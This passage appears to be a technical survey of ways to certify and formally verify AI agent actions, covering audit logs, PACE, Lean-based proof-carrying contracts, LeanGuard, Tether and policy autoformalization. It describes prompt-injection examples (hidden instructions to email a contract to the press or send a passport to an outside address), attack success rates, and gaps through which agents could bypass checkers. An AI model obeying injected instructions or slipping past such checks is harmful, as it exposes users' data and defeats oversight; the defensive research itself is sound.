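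Pr[false pass] ≤ q_g F_g + q_r F_r + q_h² K + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

F_g is the chance of forging a Gateway signature, F_r is the chance of forging a Recorder signature, and K is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. The q terms count the opportunities for each. The last three terms are the chances of three deployment failures, namely an unrecorded effect, an undeclared dependency and a clock fault.

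For example, if an attacker has a million chances to forge a signature and each succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, the total probability of forgery is about 3 × 10⁻³³. If one run in 10,000 has an effect that nobody recorded, ε_tc is 10⁻⁴, and the bound is about 10⁻⁴ however long the keys are. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate the deployment terms, which depend on how well a firm manages its passwords, software and clocks.

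The proof is simple, as they acknowledge. It lists the ways each guarantee could fail while the records still pass, assigns each failure to a term and adds up the terms. The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the Gateway's or the Recorder's signing key, so the bound has no term for a stolen key.

An undeclared dependency is an input that affected the run but isn't in R. For example, the email tool might look up "outside counsel" in an address book that the system never captured. I₅ₐ would hold, because it covers only the declared inputs, but a replay next month could produce a different address. No validator can find such an input from the trace alone.

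The theorem's only assumption about clocks is that the Recorder's time never runs backwards. That seems too weak for a firm that cares about real deadlines. A clock that is always an hour slow satisfies the assumption, but it would let the agent send an email up to an hour after its contract expired.

Unrecorded effects are the most serious of the three because they can hide a violation completely. Rhodes and Kang reduce this risk by giving only the Effector the credentials to act. They prove that every change is recorded if four conditions hold:

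1. Every lasting change within the system's declared boundary requires the Effector's credentials.
2. The Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement before it makes the change.
3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. The Recorder's signing key is safe.

In the email example, the agent has no mail password and the mail server accepts messages only from the Effector. The agent can still propose an email to the press, but it can't send it itself. A security team can then investigate who holds credentials for the mail server, instead of working from a vague requirement to log everything. A single forgotten service account, or a web form through which the agent can send messages, would break the guarantee.

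The Recorder acknowledges the event before the email leaves, so the record may include emails that the mail server then rejected. The four conditions therefore establish that the record is complete, but not that every recorded event happened.

### Replaying a run

Rhodes and Kang also prove that a valid run can be replayed exactly if the replay software is deterministic and R contains every input that mattered. The replay starts from the same state and processes the events in the same order. If each step receives the same inputs, it produces the same next state, so the final result is the same.

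Language models don't easily meet this requirement. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding can make hosted models give different answers to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero. Most systems therefore store the model's answers instead of calling the model again. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the software hashes each request during a replay and uses the stored response with the same hash.

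Storing answers also makes replay fast. Hu and colleagues' system rechecked a stored record in 1.31 milliseconds, while running the task again took 16.88 seconds. Replaying stored answers can show that the recorded steps lead to the recorded result, but not that the model would act the same way again or that the stored answers were genuine.

A live rerun tests whether the agent behaves consistently, but the agent's tools may return different data the second time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends freezing the environment and deciding in advance what happens if the agent makes a call with no stored response. *NovaFabric* (2026) states a separate guarantee for each of its five replay modes and doesn't promise to reproduce a hosted model's output exactly. An operator that offers a "replayable" log should specify which kind of replay the log supports.

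### Tests of the prototype

AlphaBitCore built a prototype of Proof of Execution and measured it on a single machine, with 1,000 trials for each workload.

| Workload | Without the system | With the system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% |
| Five steps in sequence | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% |
| Batch of 50 in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% |

The system added about 2.7 milliseconds regardless of the workload, so the percentage overhead falls as the job gets longer. The Gateway would take longer to check a more complicated policy than the one tested.

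The record of a typical eight-event run compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, not counting the captured inputs in R. Those inputs could add ten to a hundred times as much for an agent that reads long documents.

The company also ran 10,000 trials of each type of attack, altering traces and simulating actions that skipped the Gateway. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every unaltered trace. Rhodes and Kang note that this follows from the design, since altering an event breaks the hash chain and an action that skips the Gateway has no decision to cite. The tests didn't measure how often a real deployment leaks credentials or misses an effect, the failures that contribute most to the bound. The company was also testing its own system on a single node, and has left tests on several machines for later work.

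### Certificates across different platforms

Proof of Execution assumes that every action passes through one Gateway. Many firms run agents on several platforms, some of which let outside software stop an action while others only hand over a log afterwards. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, designed a certificate for this situation. (This is Zexun Wang of Ond Holdings, not the Wang who built NanoZK.) The certificate for an action a has five parts:

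C(a) = (E, Q_r, Q_h, P, I)

E describes the action, including its authorisation, its destination and the account it used. Q_r holds receipts from the platform that ran the action, and Q_h holds human approvals. P contains the material needed to replay the action, and I contains hashes, attestations or other integrity evidence. The system fills in the certificate as it decides whether the action may proceed, opens a record, notes the agent's assumptions, waits for any required approval and records the outcome.

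The certificate also specifies how much force an approval had, distinguishing one that could have stopped the email from one that the system imported from a log after the email was sent. Many logs would show both as "approved", but P-7 requires approval before an email leaves, so the difference decides whether the email complied.

To verify a certificate, the software recomputes the action description, risk rating, policy snapshot and bundle hash, then compares them with the stored versions. It reports any missing evidence, mismatched hash, changed policy or substantially different risk rating. Blocked actions also get certificates, which Wang calls non-execution proofs. The coverage argument implies that such a proof can show only that the action didn't happen by a route the system controls.

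Wang tested the system on 96 traces, produced by running 24 templates on four types of platform. The system chose the expected response every time, whether that was to allow the action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. Fixed rules were right in 58% of cases and a single risk score in 38%. When Wang removed information about the destination and account, accuracy fell to 87.5%. The average delay was 0.35 milliseconds.

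These results are hard to assess because Wang withholds the scenarios and policy thresholds, so nobody outside the company can check whether it tuned the rules to the benchmark. The system obtained 51.6% of the platform receipts it expected, partly because some platforms only export records, yet it counted every trace as ready for replay. A successful replay is therefore weak evidence that the record is complete. Unlike Rhodes and Kang, Wang offers no theorem that limits the chance of a false certificate.

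### PACE and its two versions

Proof of Execution certifies a run once its events are in the record. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead produces certificates for each tool call just before it takes effect. It focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. For example, one of the case papers might contain a hidden instruction for the document agent to email the contract to press@example.net.

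PACE produces two certificates for the resulting call. One, the path certificate, covers where the call's contents came from. PACE keeps a graph that links pieces of data to the calls that used them. Here, one path runs from the hidden text through the recipient's address to the email. The certificate specifies a cut, a set of links whose removal separates untrusted text and protected data from the unsafe effect, and how to enforce it, usually by blocking the call.

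The effect certificate matches each effect of the call to a permission that covers it. PACE derives these permissions only from the user's authenticated request, so nothing the agent reads can add to them. If the user asked only for an email to the outside lawyer, no permission covers emailing the press.

A verifier rebuilds the graph from the record and checks ten conditions, including that the cut separates what it should, that the software can enforce every part of the cut and that nothing relevant has since changed. For the effect certificate, it reruns nine checks, including those for authorisation, confidentiality and budget. However, the verifier uses the same graph-building code and labels as the software that produces the certificates, so both will miss any tool effect that nobody declared.

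Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for PACE-C, a version in which a call must pass both the path check and the effect check. All their experiments use another version, PACE-P, which can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check authorises it. A restored call may still carry untrusted text to an unsafe effect, so the path guarantee does not cover it. PACE-P can also repair a call without checking the result again.

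In experiments covering eight benchmarks and three language models, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the strongest type of attack succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna every time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE-P. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%.

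The group also ran an automated search for better attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases. The search succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE-P, though with so few cases the true success rate against PACE-P could be as high as 11%. The search covered only attacks whose goal lay outside the user's permissions. In a wider audit of 629 combinations of task and attack, about 40% of the attack goals passed the authorisation check, so that check alone wouldn't stop those attacks.

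A separate experiment switched parts of the system on and off, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B on a subset of the cases.

| Configuration | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check only | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check only | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
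| Full PACE-P | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stopped the attacks largely by preventing the agent from doing its work. PACE-P recovers much of the lost usefulness by restoring blocked calls, which PACE-C never does. Li and colleagues didn't test PACE-C, but it would probably have completed about as few tasks as the path check alone. If so, PACE-C, the version with the full guarantee, would be of little use for this kind of work.

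## Formal proofs that a proposed action obeys the rules

PACE's verifier approves a tool call by rerunning a fixed set of checks, which works only for rules that a program can decide immediately. Alternatively, the agent can supply a mathematical proof that the call obeys the rule, and the verifier then only has to check the proof.

This division of labour comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997. A program arrives with a proof that it is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to trust whoever found the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding one. Similarly, it takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check the answer, 83 and 97.

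### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the idea to every tool call an agent makes. The parties first agree on a contract. It may bind a person's own assistant, or an agent that a client hires from another company and can't inspect. The contract has five main parts:

- A set of states. Each state s describes what matters for the agreement, such as balances, files, grants and messages.
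- A constraint C, which every state must satisfy while the contract is active.
- A view, which is the part of the state that the agent can see.
- The tools, each with a model D. D(i, s, s′) holds if the system could be in state s′ at some point while the tool runs with input i from state s.
- A control routine, which starts the contract, keeps it within C between calls and ends it, for example at a deadline.

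The parties specify conditions that must stay true instead of listing the calls the agent may make. A contract with a total budget, for instance, needs no limit on individual payments. The agent chooses the amounts and proves that each payment, including any fees, keeps the total within the budget.

The statement that the agent must prove is called the obligation. For a call with input i and a view v, it is

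for every active state s with View(s) = v and C(s): [∃s′ D(i, s, s′)] ∧ [∀s′ D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)]

The ∀s′ part requires the constraint to hold whatever happens during the call, including halfway through. The ∃s′ part requires the model to allow at least one outcome, because a call with no outcomes would otherwise pass trivially. The proof has to work for every state that fits the view, so the agent can't make convenient assumptions about what it can't see.

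A program called the Airlock enforces the contract. It runs the agent in a sandbox and holds the credentials that the tools need. Both parties can use attestation to verify which version of the Airlock is running. Each call goes through four steps:

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes the agent's view of it.
2. The agent replies with a tool, an input and a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the obligation itself, so the agent can't prove an easier statement instead.
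4. A small proof checker, in this case Lean's kernel, checks the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the call once and logs the request with its proof.

If the proof is wrong or missing, the proposed action does not run. The agent receives an error message and can correct the proof, change the action or choose another plan. The state may change during the search for a proof, so the proof has to cover every state that could arise within a specified number of control steps, after which the request expires.

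Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the constraint C holds at every moment, whatever the agent does. The proof is by induction. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and no control step or admitted call can lead to a state that doesn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish its work, because an agent that can't find any proofs can't act.

The group has published its code and proofs in Lean, but doesn't list a trial with working agents among its contributions. The paper is good evidence that the guarantee follows from the assumptions, but much weaker evidence that today's agents could find the proofs needed for ordinary office work.

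### The email rule as an obligation

Ciliberto and colleagues work through a rule for sending documents that resembles P-7. Their version has a fixed list of allowed pairs of document and recipient. For P-7, the list has to grow as people approve grants. Let Sent(s) be the set of pairs (d, r) such that the agent has emailed file d to outside address r, and let Approved(s) be the set of pairs that a signed-in person has approved in a grant. The rule becomes

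C(s): Sent(s) ⊆ Approved(s)

This must hold at every moment, so an approval that arrives after the email has left is too late. The model of the email tool is

Sent(s) ⊆ Sent(s′) ⊆ Sent(s) ∪ {(d, r)} and Approved(s) ⊆ Approved(s′)

The call may or may not deliver d to r, but it sends nothing else, and past approvals stay on record. The proof then only has to show that (d, r) is in Approved(s) for every state s that fits the agent's view.

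Suppose the view includes the server's grants. For the email of 4 March, the agent's proof cites grant g-5531. Lean confirms that the grant's recipient and file hash match those of the email and that a person approved the grant, so the Airlock sends the email.

When the agent tries to email press@example.net, the obligation is false because no grant covers the pair. No proof of it exists, so the Airlock rejects whatever the agent submits. The user's confirmation in the chat interface doesn't help, because Approved contains only approvals from the authorization server. The agent can ask for a grant and try again.

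If the view hid the grants, the agent would have to prove that the pair is approved whatever the server's log contains, which is impossible. The Airlock would then also reject the 4 March email, which complied with the rule, so a rejection doesn't show that a call would have broken it.

The formula also lets one grant cover sending the same file to the same person any number of times, because Sent is a set and repeats don't change it. P-7 doesn't forbid this, but a firm that wanted each grant to work only once would have to count emails.

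### Rules that need judgement

The main example in Ciliberto and colleagues shows how a contract can include a semantic rule. A family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Both sides agree in advance on a language model and a prompt to produce the ratings.

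In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the proof fails. The agent requests a rating and gets 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded answer. It eventually books another hotel with a rating of 8 for €900. The agent then receives a message asking it to send the passport to x@visa.io, but it can't prove that this recipient is allowed. The Airlock blocks the first booking and the sending of the passport without detecting the commission or the injected instruction. Once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases €300 to the agency without asking the family.

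As with an attested guardrail, the proof shows only which output the agreed model produced, so a poor hotel could still get an 8 if its photos are misleading.

### Proving that the checker is correct

A program can decide P-7 by looking up the grant, without any proof from the agent. The firm then has to know that the program applies the policy correctly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, prove this once, when they build the policy. Their program admits a call if and only if

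- at least one permission covers it
- every applicable requirement holds
- no prohibition applies
- the program found all the data it needed, in the right form

The last condition matters when, for example, a rule forbids emailing anyone on a list of competitors and the list fails to load. A poorly written program might find no match and send the email. LeanGuard treats the missing list as an error and blocks the call.

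Rules can also refer to earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of such rules separately in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the sequence of events. They then prove in Lean that the program's answer matches the definition for every possible history, and the agent itself never writes a proof.

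The group tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. When LeanGuard blocked a call, one version reported only the block to the agent, while another also named the broken rule and added a hint. A second benchmark, DTap, tests resistance to prompt injection.

| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
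| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: runs flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks succeeding | 57.9% | Not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks succeeding | 22.3% | Not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | Not tested | 12.5% |

The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because the group couldn't check afterwards whether customers had confirmed each action. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the design, because they counted violations with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces.

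The model judge compared each run with the benchmark's full written policy, so it helps show what the Lean rules left out. The group audited the 88 runs that the judge still flagged when LeanGuard ran with feedback. In some, the judge was wrong because it couldn't see data that LeanGuard had used. In others, the agent broke a rule that nobody had formalised, such as one against transferring a customer to a human too early. In a smaller number, LeanGuard correctly applied its rules to faulty confirmation records, including one type that lost the customer's limit on a payment.

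### Proving a whole plan before it starts

An agent can comply at every step and still reach a point where it has no permitted way to finish its task. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan and verifying all of it before any tool runs. The plan is a kind of flowchart with tool calls and conditions for each branch. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy.

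In one of the group's examples, an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the agent has checked that the passenger hasn't taken any of the flights. The agent's plan is to look up the reservation, calculate its age and cancel if the age is 24 hours or less. The verifier tracks which facts the agent will have established at each step. By the cancellation step, the agent will have established the booking's age but not whether the passenger has taken any of the flights, so the plan fails and the planner has to repair it. Similarly, if the document agent's plan emailed a file without first looking up a grant, the verifier could reject the plan before the agent read any pages.

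Soteria verifies common procedures separately to keep the proofs manageable. A plan to cancel a booking and refund the customer can then combine two verified procedures, and the verifier can check the plan using only the stated requirements and results of each.

A verified plan guarantees compliance only if the agent follows it, so Soteria also checks each call during the run and blocks any that would break a rule. If the planner can't produce a fully verified plan within a set number of attempts, the agent works from a partly verified one under the same monitoring.

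He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four language models. Every run complied with the formal rules, compared with at most 93% of runs with other methods. Soteria's task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. The monitor would have ensured compliance without a verified plan, so the plan probably helps mainly by increasing the number of completed tasks. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for another way forward.

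### Proving something about the policy itself

Even a correctly applied policy may fail to prevent what its author meant to forbid, especially when an agent can split a forbidden action into several harmless-looking steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that run shell commands, which can do this easily. For example, an agent could copy a confidential file into a report and upload the report an hour later.

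Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and intercepts its network traffic. It uses the operating system's records to infer what the command did, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy allows the action, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

Tether gives every file a label so that it can follow information across steps. Suppose servers.csv is labeled sensitive and report.txt is labeled public. The agent can upload report.txt. If it then copies servers.csv over report.txt, report.txt becomes sensitive, and Tether blocks the same upload command it allowed before. Tether would also block the upload if the agent passed the data through ten temporary files first.

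Since the policies are Lean programs, an author can prove general statements about them, for example that no agent can use the network after reading a sensitive file. Such a statement covers runs of any length. The usual proof is by induction, which shows that the statement holds at the start and that no permitted action can make it false. Tether describes every command in terms of eleven basic actions, so there are only eleven cases to consider.

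The group ran Tether on two benchmarks for coding agents, with one policy for all tasks.

| Benchmark | Attack runs | Harmless runs | In-scope attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 | 218 | 100% | 2.3% |
| LinuxArena | 145 | 1,372 | 100% | 5.0% |

The percentages cover only runs that Tether can fully trace. They exclude attacks that misuse only permitted operations, and attacks that work through a database or background process, although Tether can detect and block contact with either. Some of the false alarms come from deliberate caution. If a script reads one file and writes another, Tether assumes data passed between them.

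### Effects on task success and speed

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and highlighted a result they call the verifier tax. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

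LeanGuard's results suggest that the loss in task performance depends largely on whether the policy leaves the agent a permitted way to do the task. On τ²-bench it usually did, and the loss with feedback was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Without feedback, the loss was 3.8 points, which was statistically significant. In the DTap test, agents were allowed to read data but not to change anything, so those that had to make a booking or a trade failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

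Feedback also reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents later carried out 48 of the blocked actions properly, up from 34, but they still did not complete most of them.

Formal proofs can be fast. Sankar and colleagues built a tool that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call and proves in Lean that the policy allows the new version. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, the tool could reduce a proposed payment of 70 to 40. On old τ²-bench runs, it repaired 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of their arguments. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds and at most 70, and checking a repair took a median of 8 milliseconds.

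These proofs mostly involve simple comparisons and arithmetic, and the tool had at most 32 changes to try for each call. A contract with uncertain fees and several services could require much longer searches. Processing a file of up to 416 replayed decisions took 43 to 50 seconds, almost all of it spent loading Lean and its mathematical library. A checker that has to approve calls during a run should therefore stay loaded.

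### What every proof assumes

A proof shows that a call complies within a model of the world, so someone has to check that the model matches the real one. Ciliberto and colleagues state their assumptions, which include some about the Airlock and the proof checker and one that the constraint captures what the parties want. The other systems also depend, in some form, on correct tool models, an accurate record of the state and a checker that cannot be bypassed.

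In the model of the email tool above, a call sends one file to one recipient. If the recipient's address is a mailing list, the file may reach forty people. The proof would still be valid, because the model doesn't include mailing lists. The firm could widen the model so that any email might be forwarded to anyone, but then the agent could never prove that an email complied, and the Airlock would block every email. A model therefore has to include everything the tool can do without including so much that nothing is provable.

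Soteria can catch some inaccurate tool descriptions during a run. After each call, it compares the result with the tool's description and stops the run if they differ. This check wouldn't detect the mailing list, because the email tool would report an ordinary delivery.

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, offers some evidence of how much incomplete conditions matter. His company's system uses Lean to check stated conditions before and after each agent action. In a test on a small file system, it blocked 67% of planted unsafe actions, short of its 95% target but well above the 28% blocked by a simple list of forbidden patterns. It didn't block any legitimate deletions or similar actions. The proofs were sound, but the conditions didn't cover everything that made an action unsafe. The log showed which conditions would have to be extended to stop the remaining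 attacks.

Keeping the state accurate depends on the order of events. In the payment tool that Ciliberto and colleagues describe, the Airlock records each instruction before sending it, much as Proof of Execution records an event before its effect, and keeps the entry even if the request times out. Even then, the budget is safe only if the provider stays within the limit in each instruction. For P-7, the Airlock would also have to authenticate the authorization server's replies.

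Parties don't have to repeat this work for every contract. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each with its own tools, models and conditions, and prove that the guarantees of a payment module and a booking module still hold in a contract that uses both, as long as neither module causes changes that the other's model rules out.

Finally, the agent must be able to act only through the checker. The Airlock's sandbox has no network connection, except to the agent's model provider if the contract allows it. That exception matters for confidential work, because the provider receives whatever the agent puts in its prompts.

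Attacks can also bypass the checker through the agent's text. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard with feedback. LeanGuard admitted no calls that changed anything in these attacks, and in 158 of them it admitted no calls at all. The harm was in what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Whether anyone needs the proof afterwards

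Stored proofs let an outside customer check that an agent's calls complied with the rules. Without them, the customer may have only the firm's word that the checker was switched on and working. The Airlock's log contains the recorded states and every admitted request with its proof, and both the firm and the customer can read it. The customer can run the proofs through a separate copy of Lean and confirm that each call complied, given the recorded states. A firm that trusts its own checker to block every call that breaks the rules may reasonably think stored proofs add nothing, since any call that ran must have complied.

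A stored proof saves the customer little work for a rule like P-7, because a customer with the same records could compare the recipient, hash and approval again. Sankar and colleagues checked LeanGuard in this way, replaying its logs and reproducing all 7,720 of its decisions. A stored proof saves much more work when compliance is hard to decide, for example when it depends on every fee that a series of bookings might incur.

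Blocked calls may also matter to an auditor. Ciliberto and colleagues define the Airlock's log to include only accepted requests, so it wouldn't show that an agent had tried twenty times to email the press. In LeanGuard's replay, however, Lean also confirmed each of the 1,613 refusals under the policy as a theorem. A firm can therefore log and prove its refusals too, for rules that a program can decide.

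## Turning written rules into checkable ones

A proof that an email complied shows only that it satisfied the rule as encoded in the checker, which may differ from the rule people wrote and from what they meant by it. Suppose whoever formalised P-7 forgot to require that approval come before the email. If the agent emailed a contract at 10:02 and a person approved it at 14:00, the checker could still produce a valid proof that the email complied.

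A gap between the written rule and the checked one can arise in four main ways.

| Source of the gap | Example | Would a better formal rule close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation error | The formal version of P-7 accepts an approval given after the email left | Yes, once someone notices the error |
| Semantic rule | An email identifies a client by description, without her name | Partly, because a rule can list names and numbers but not every possible description |
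| Harm spread over several steps | Three transfers of 4,000 each pass a limit of 10,000 per transfer | Yes, if the checker keeps a running total for the right payee |
| Harm that no rule names | The agent pastes a contract into the body of an email, and P-7 covers only attachments | Only after someone has thought of it |

### Translation errors

The core of P-7 can be written as

for every email e: External(e) ∧ Attachment(e) ⇒ ∃g [Covers(g, e) ∧ time(g) < time(e)]

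Covers(g, e) means that a signed-in person approved grant g for this recipient and this file. The faulty version doesn't check the file. Both versions are well-formed, so a proof checker accepts either.

Firms increasingly use language models for this kind of translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists common errors: models misuse the formal language, strengthen the original claim, fit the formula to the usual cases, or leave a part out, as in the faulty P-7. A separate problem is that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formula. P-7, for instance, refers to "an outside address", which may or may not include a contractor's mailbox on the firm's own domain.

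Passing the formal language's own checks is weak evidence of a correct translation. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate ordinary language into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's translations, but only 57.7% kept the original meaning. Across eight systems, the gap between these two rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Showing the agent Lean's error messages helped more than any other tool, but nearly half of the extra translations Lean accepted as a result had the wrong meaning.

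A language model graded the translations and sometimes rejected faithful ones. For two models newer than the grader, a check found real translation errors in only 4 of 54 rejections, so the newest models may be considerably more accurate than the headline figures indicate. Dantas and colleagues report a lower figure, with only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language correct. That figure may also understate the newest models' accuracy, because it comes from one benchmark in a review that covers work back to 2022.

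A firm usually has no correct formula to check a translation against. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need one. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, another model call looks for the step that went wrong, and the system repairs that step.

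The group tried this on 227 rules from the Texas transport and wildlife codes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A separate model measured drift in meaning by comparing each original rule with its English back-translation. Drift was 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for rules that failed the solver's check as for those that passed, so the check is informative. Statutes are fairly close to company policies in style.

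But passing the test doesn't prove a translation is right. If the first translation of P-7 drops the time condition, the English version will probably read "every external email with an attachment has an approval". The second formula will then lack the condition too, and the solver will report that the two formulas agree. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A person who knows the policy still has to read the formula, or at least try it on awkward cases such as the email approved at 14:00.

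### Privacy policies as automata

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) converts a company's privacy policy into a form that a program can check while an agent runs. Four language models each read the policy and extract entries with five parts: a type of data, how it is collected, why it is used, who else receives it and how long it is kept. AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three of the four models found.

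For each type of data, AudAgent then creates an automaton, a small machine that moves between states as events occur. Suppose a policy allows an agent to collect email addresses directly from users, use them for the task, share them with Google Workspace and keep them for 30 days. When a user types an address, the automaton moves to "collected" and starts a timer. It moves to "processed" when the agent uses the address, and to "disclosed" if the agent sends it to Google Workspace. If the agent sends it to another service, the automaton has no permitted move, so AudAgent reports a violation and can block the action. In the group's tests, monitoring added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to a task.

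The group proves that the automata accept a use of data exactly when it complies with the policy model. The result depends on three conditions:

- The policy fits a simplified form, in which collection is either "direct" or "indirect" and a purpose is either "relevant" or "irrelevant".
- AudAgent detects every piece of sensitive data that the policy covers, along with the conditions of its use.
- The tables that link specific terms to general ones, such as "email address" to "contact information", are accurate.

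The simplified form loses a great deal. OpenAI's policy says the company uses location data for security and to improve the product, for example to detect unusual logins. AudAgent reduces this to "relevant". The label also means different things in the two halves of the system. In the policy model, a purpose is relevant if it relates to improving the service or the user's experience. During a run, data counts as relevant if the agent uses it later in the task. An agent that used a customer's location for an advertising task would therefore pass a purpose check meant to rule out advertising.

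The second condition failed in the group's own tests. AudAgent relies on Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector of personal data. On 100 prompts from one dataset, AudAgent found 75% of the sensitive items, and 86% of the items it flagged were correct. On 100 samples from a harder dataset, the figures were 52% and 64%. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover runs in which AudAgent misses this much of the data.

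Zheng and colleagues offer less evidence about the translation itself. They calculate that if each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, an entry with three votes out of four has about a 94% chance of being correct. But models trained on similar text probably make similar mistakes, as they recognise. The accuracy scores they report for the four models, from 0.82 to 0.98, measure agreement with the vote, so they can't show whether the vote was right. In one case, the vote left out a mention of temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy because only DeepSeek had identified it.

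### A standard format for rules

A common format could at least stop each firm from inventing its own. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies a deployed agent. Each rule in it specifies who is acting, the action, the resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. A card for P-7 might forbid the document agent to email an attachment to an outside address unless a matching grant exists. It would also list the evidence to log, such as the recipient and the file hash. Other sections cover the card's version and dates, exceptions with an approver and an expiry date, and links to standards and laws such as the EU AI Act.

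A validator checks that the card is complete and consistent. For example, it rejects a card that expires before it takes effect, or one that keeps logs for less time than the interval between reviews. These checks would catch some careless drafting but not the faulty P-7, because a card that omits the timing of the approval can still pass them. The published schema excerpt defines a condition only as a string of text, so "the email is appropriate" would fit the format just as well as a comparison of two hashes.

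Mavračić provides validated example cards for finance, healthcare and defence, which support the claim that one format can hold rules from several fields. The proposal's list of contributions includes no experiment in which an agent ran under a card, so whether agents governed by such cards break fewer rules remains untested.

### Rules that turn on meaning

The rule "Disclose nothing that identifies a client" is hard to formalise, even for a careful translator. A checker can search an email for client names, addresses and account numbers. It would miss "the dentist in Leeds who sued her landlord last spring", which may identify the client to anyone who knows her. It might also block a harmless email to a solicitor who shares a client's surname. More patterns would reduce both errors, but no list of patterns means the same as the rule.

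Some rules seem to need semantic judgement only because the agent lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases in which the right decision depends on the organisation's records, such as which documents it has restricted or which recipients are no longer active. A model can't infer these facts from the text of an email. If the organisation labels its restricted documents and lets the checker read the labels, the checker can apply the rule with a simple comparison. The organisation then relies on whoever assigns the labels to do so correctly.

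When no such field exists, one option is to let a language model judge. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this inside a formal system. It describes an agent's workflow as a series of steps, each with conditions that must hold before and after it. Lean checks that earlier steps establish what later ones need. For example, if step 2 reads a "recipient" field from a file that step 1 writes, but step 1's conditions don't guarantee that field, verification fails before the agent runs.

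Some conditions, such as "this output has the required format", have exact definitions. For the others, the system stores an explanation in ordinary language. After a run, Lean checks the exact conditions, outside programs check others, such as whether a web link works, and a language model judges the rest. Language models also write the conditions for each step.

The proof made before the run relies on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's starting conditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's final conditions. The model may still fail on a particular run, so the system inspects the run afterwards. A workflow can therefore pass verification in Lean even though its most important condition, for example that a summary omits nothing material, depends entirely on a model's opinion.

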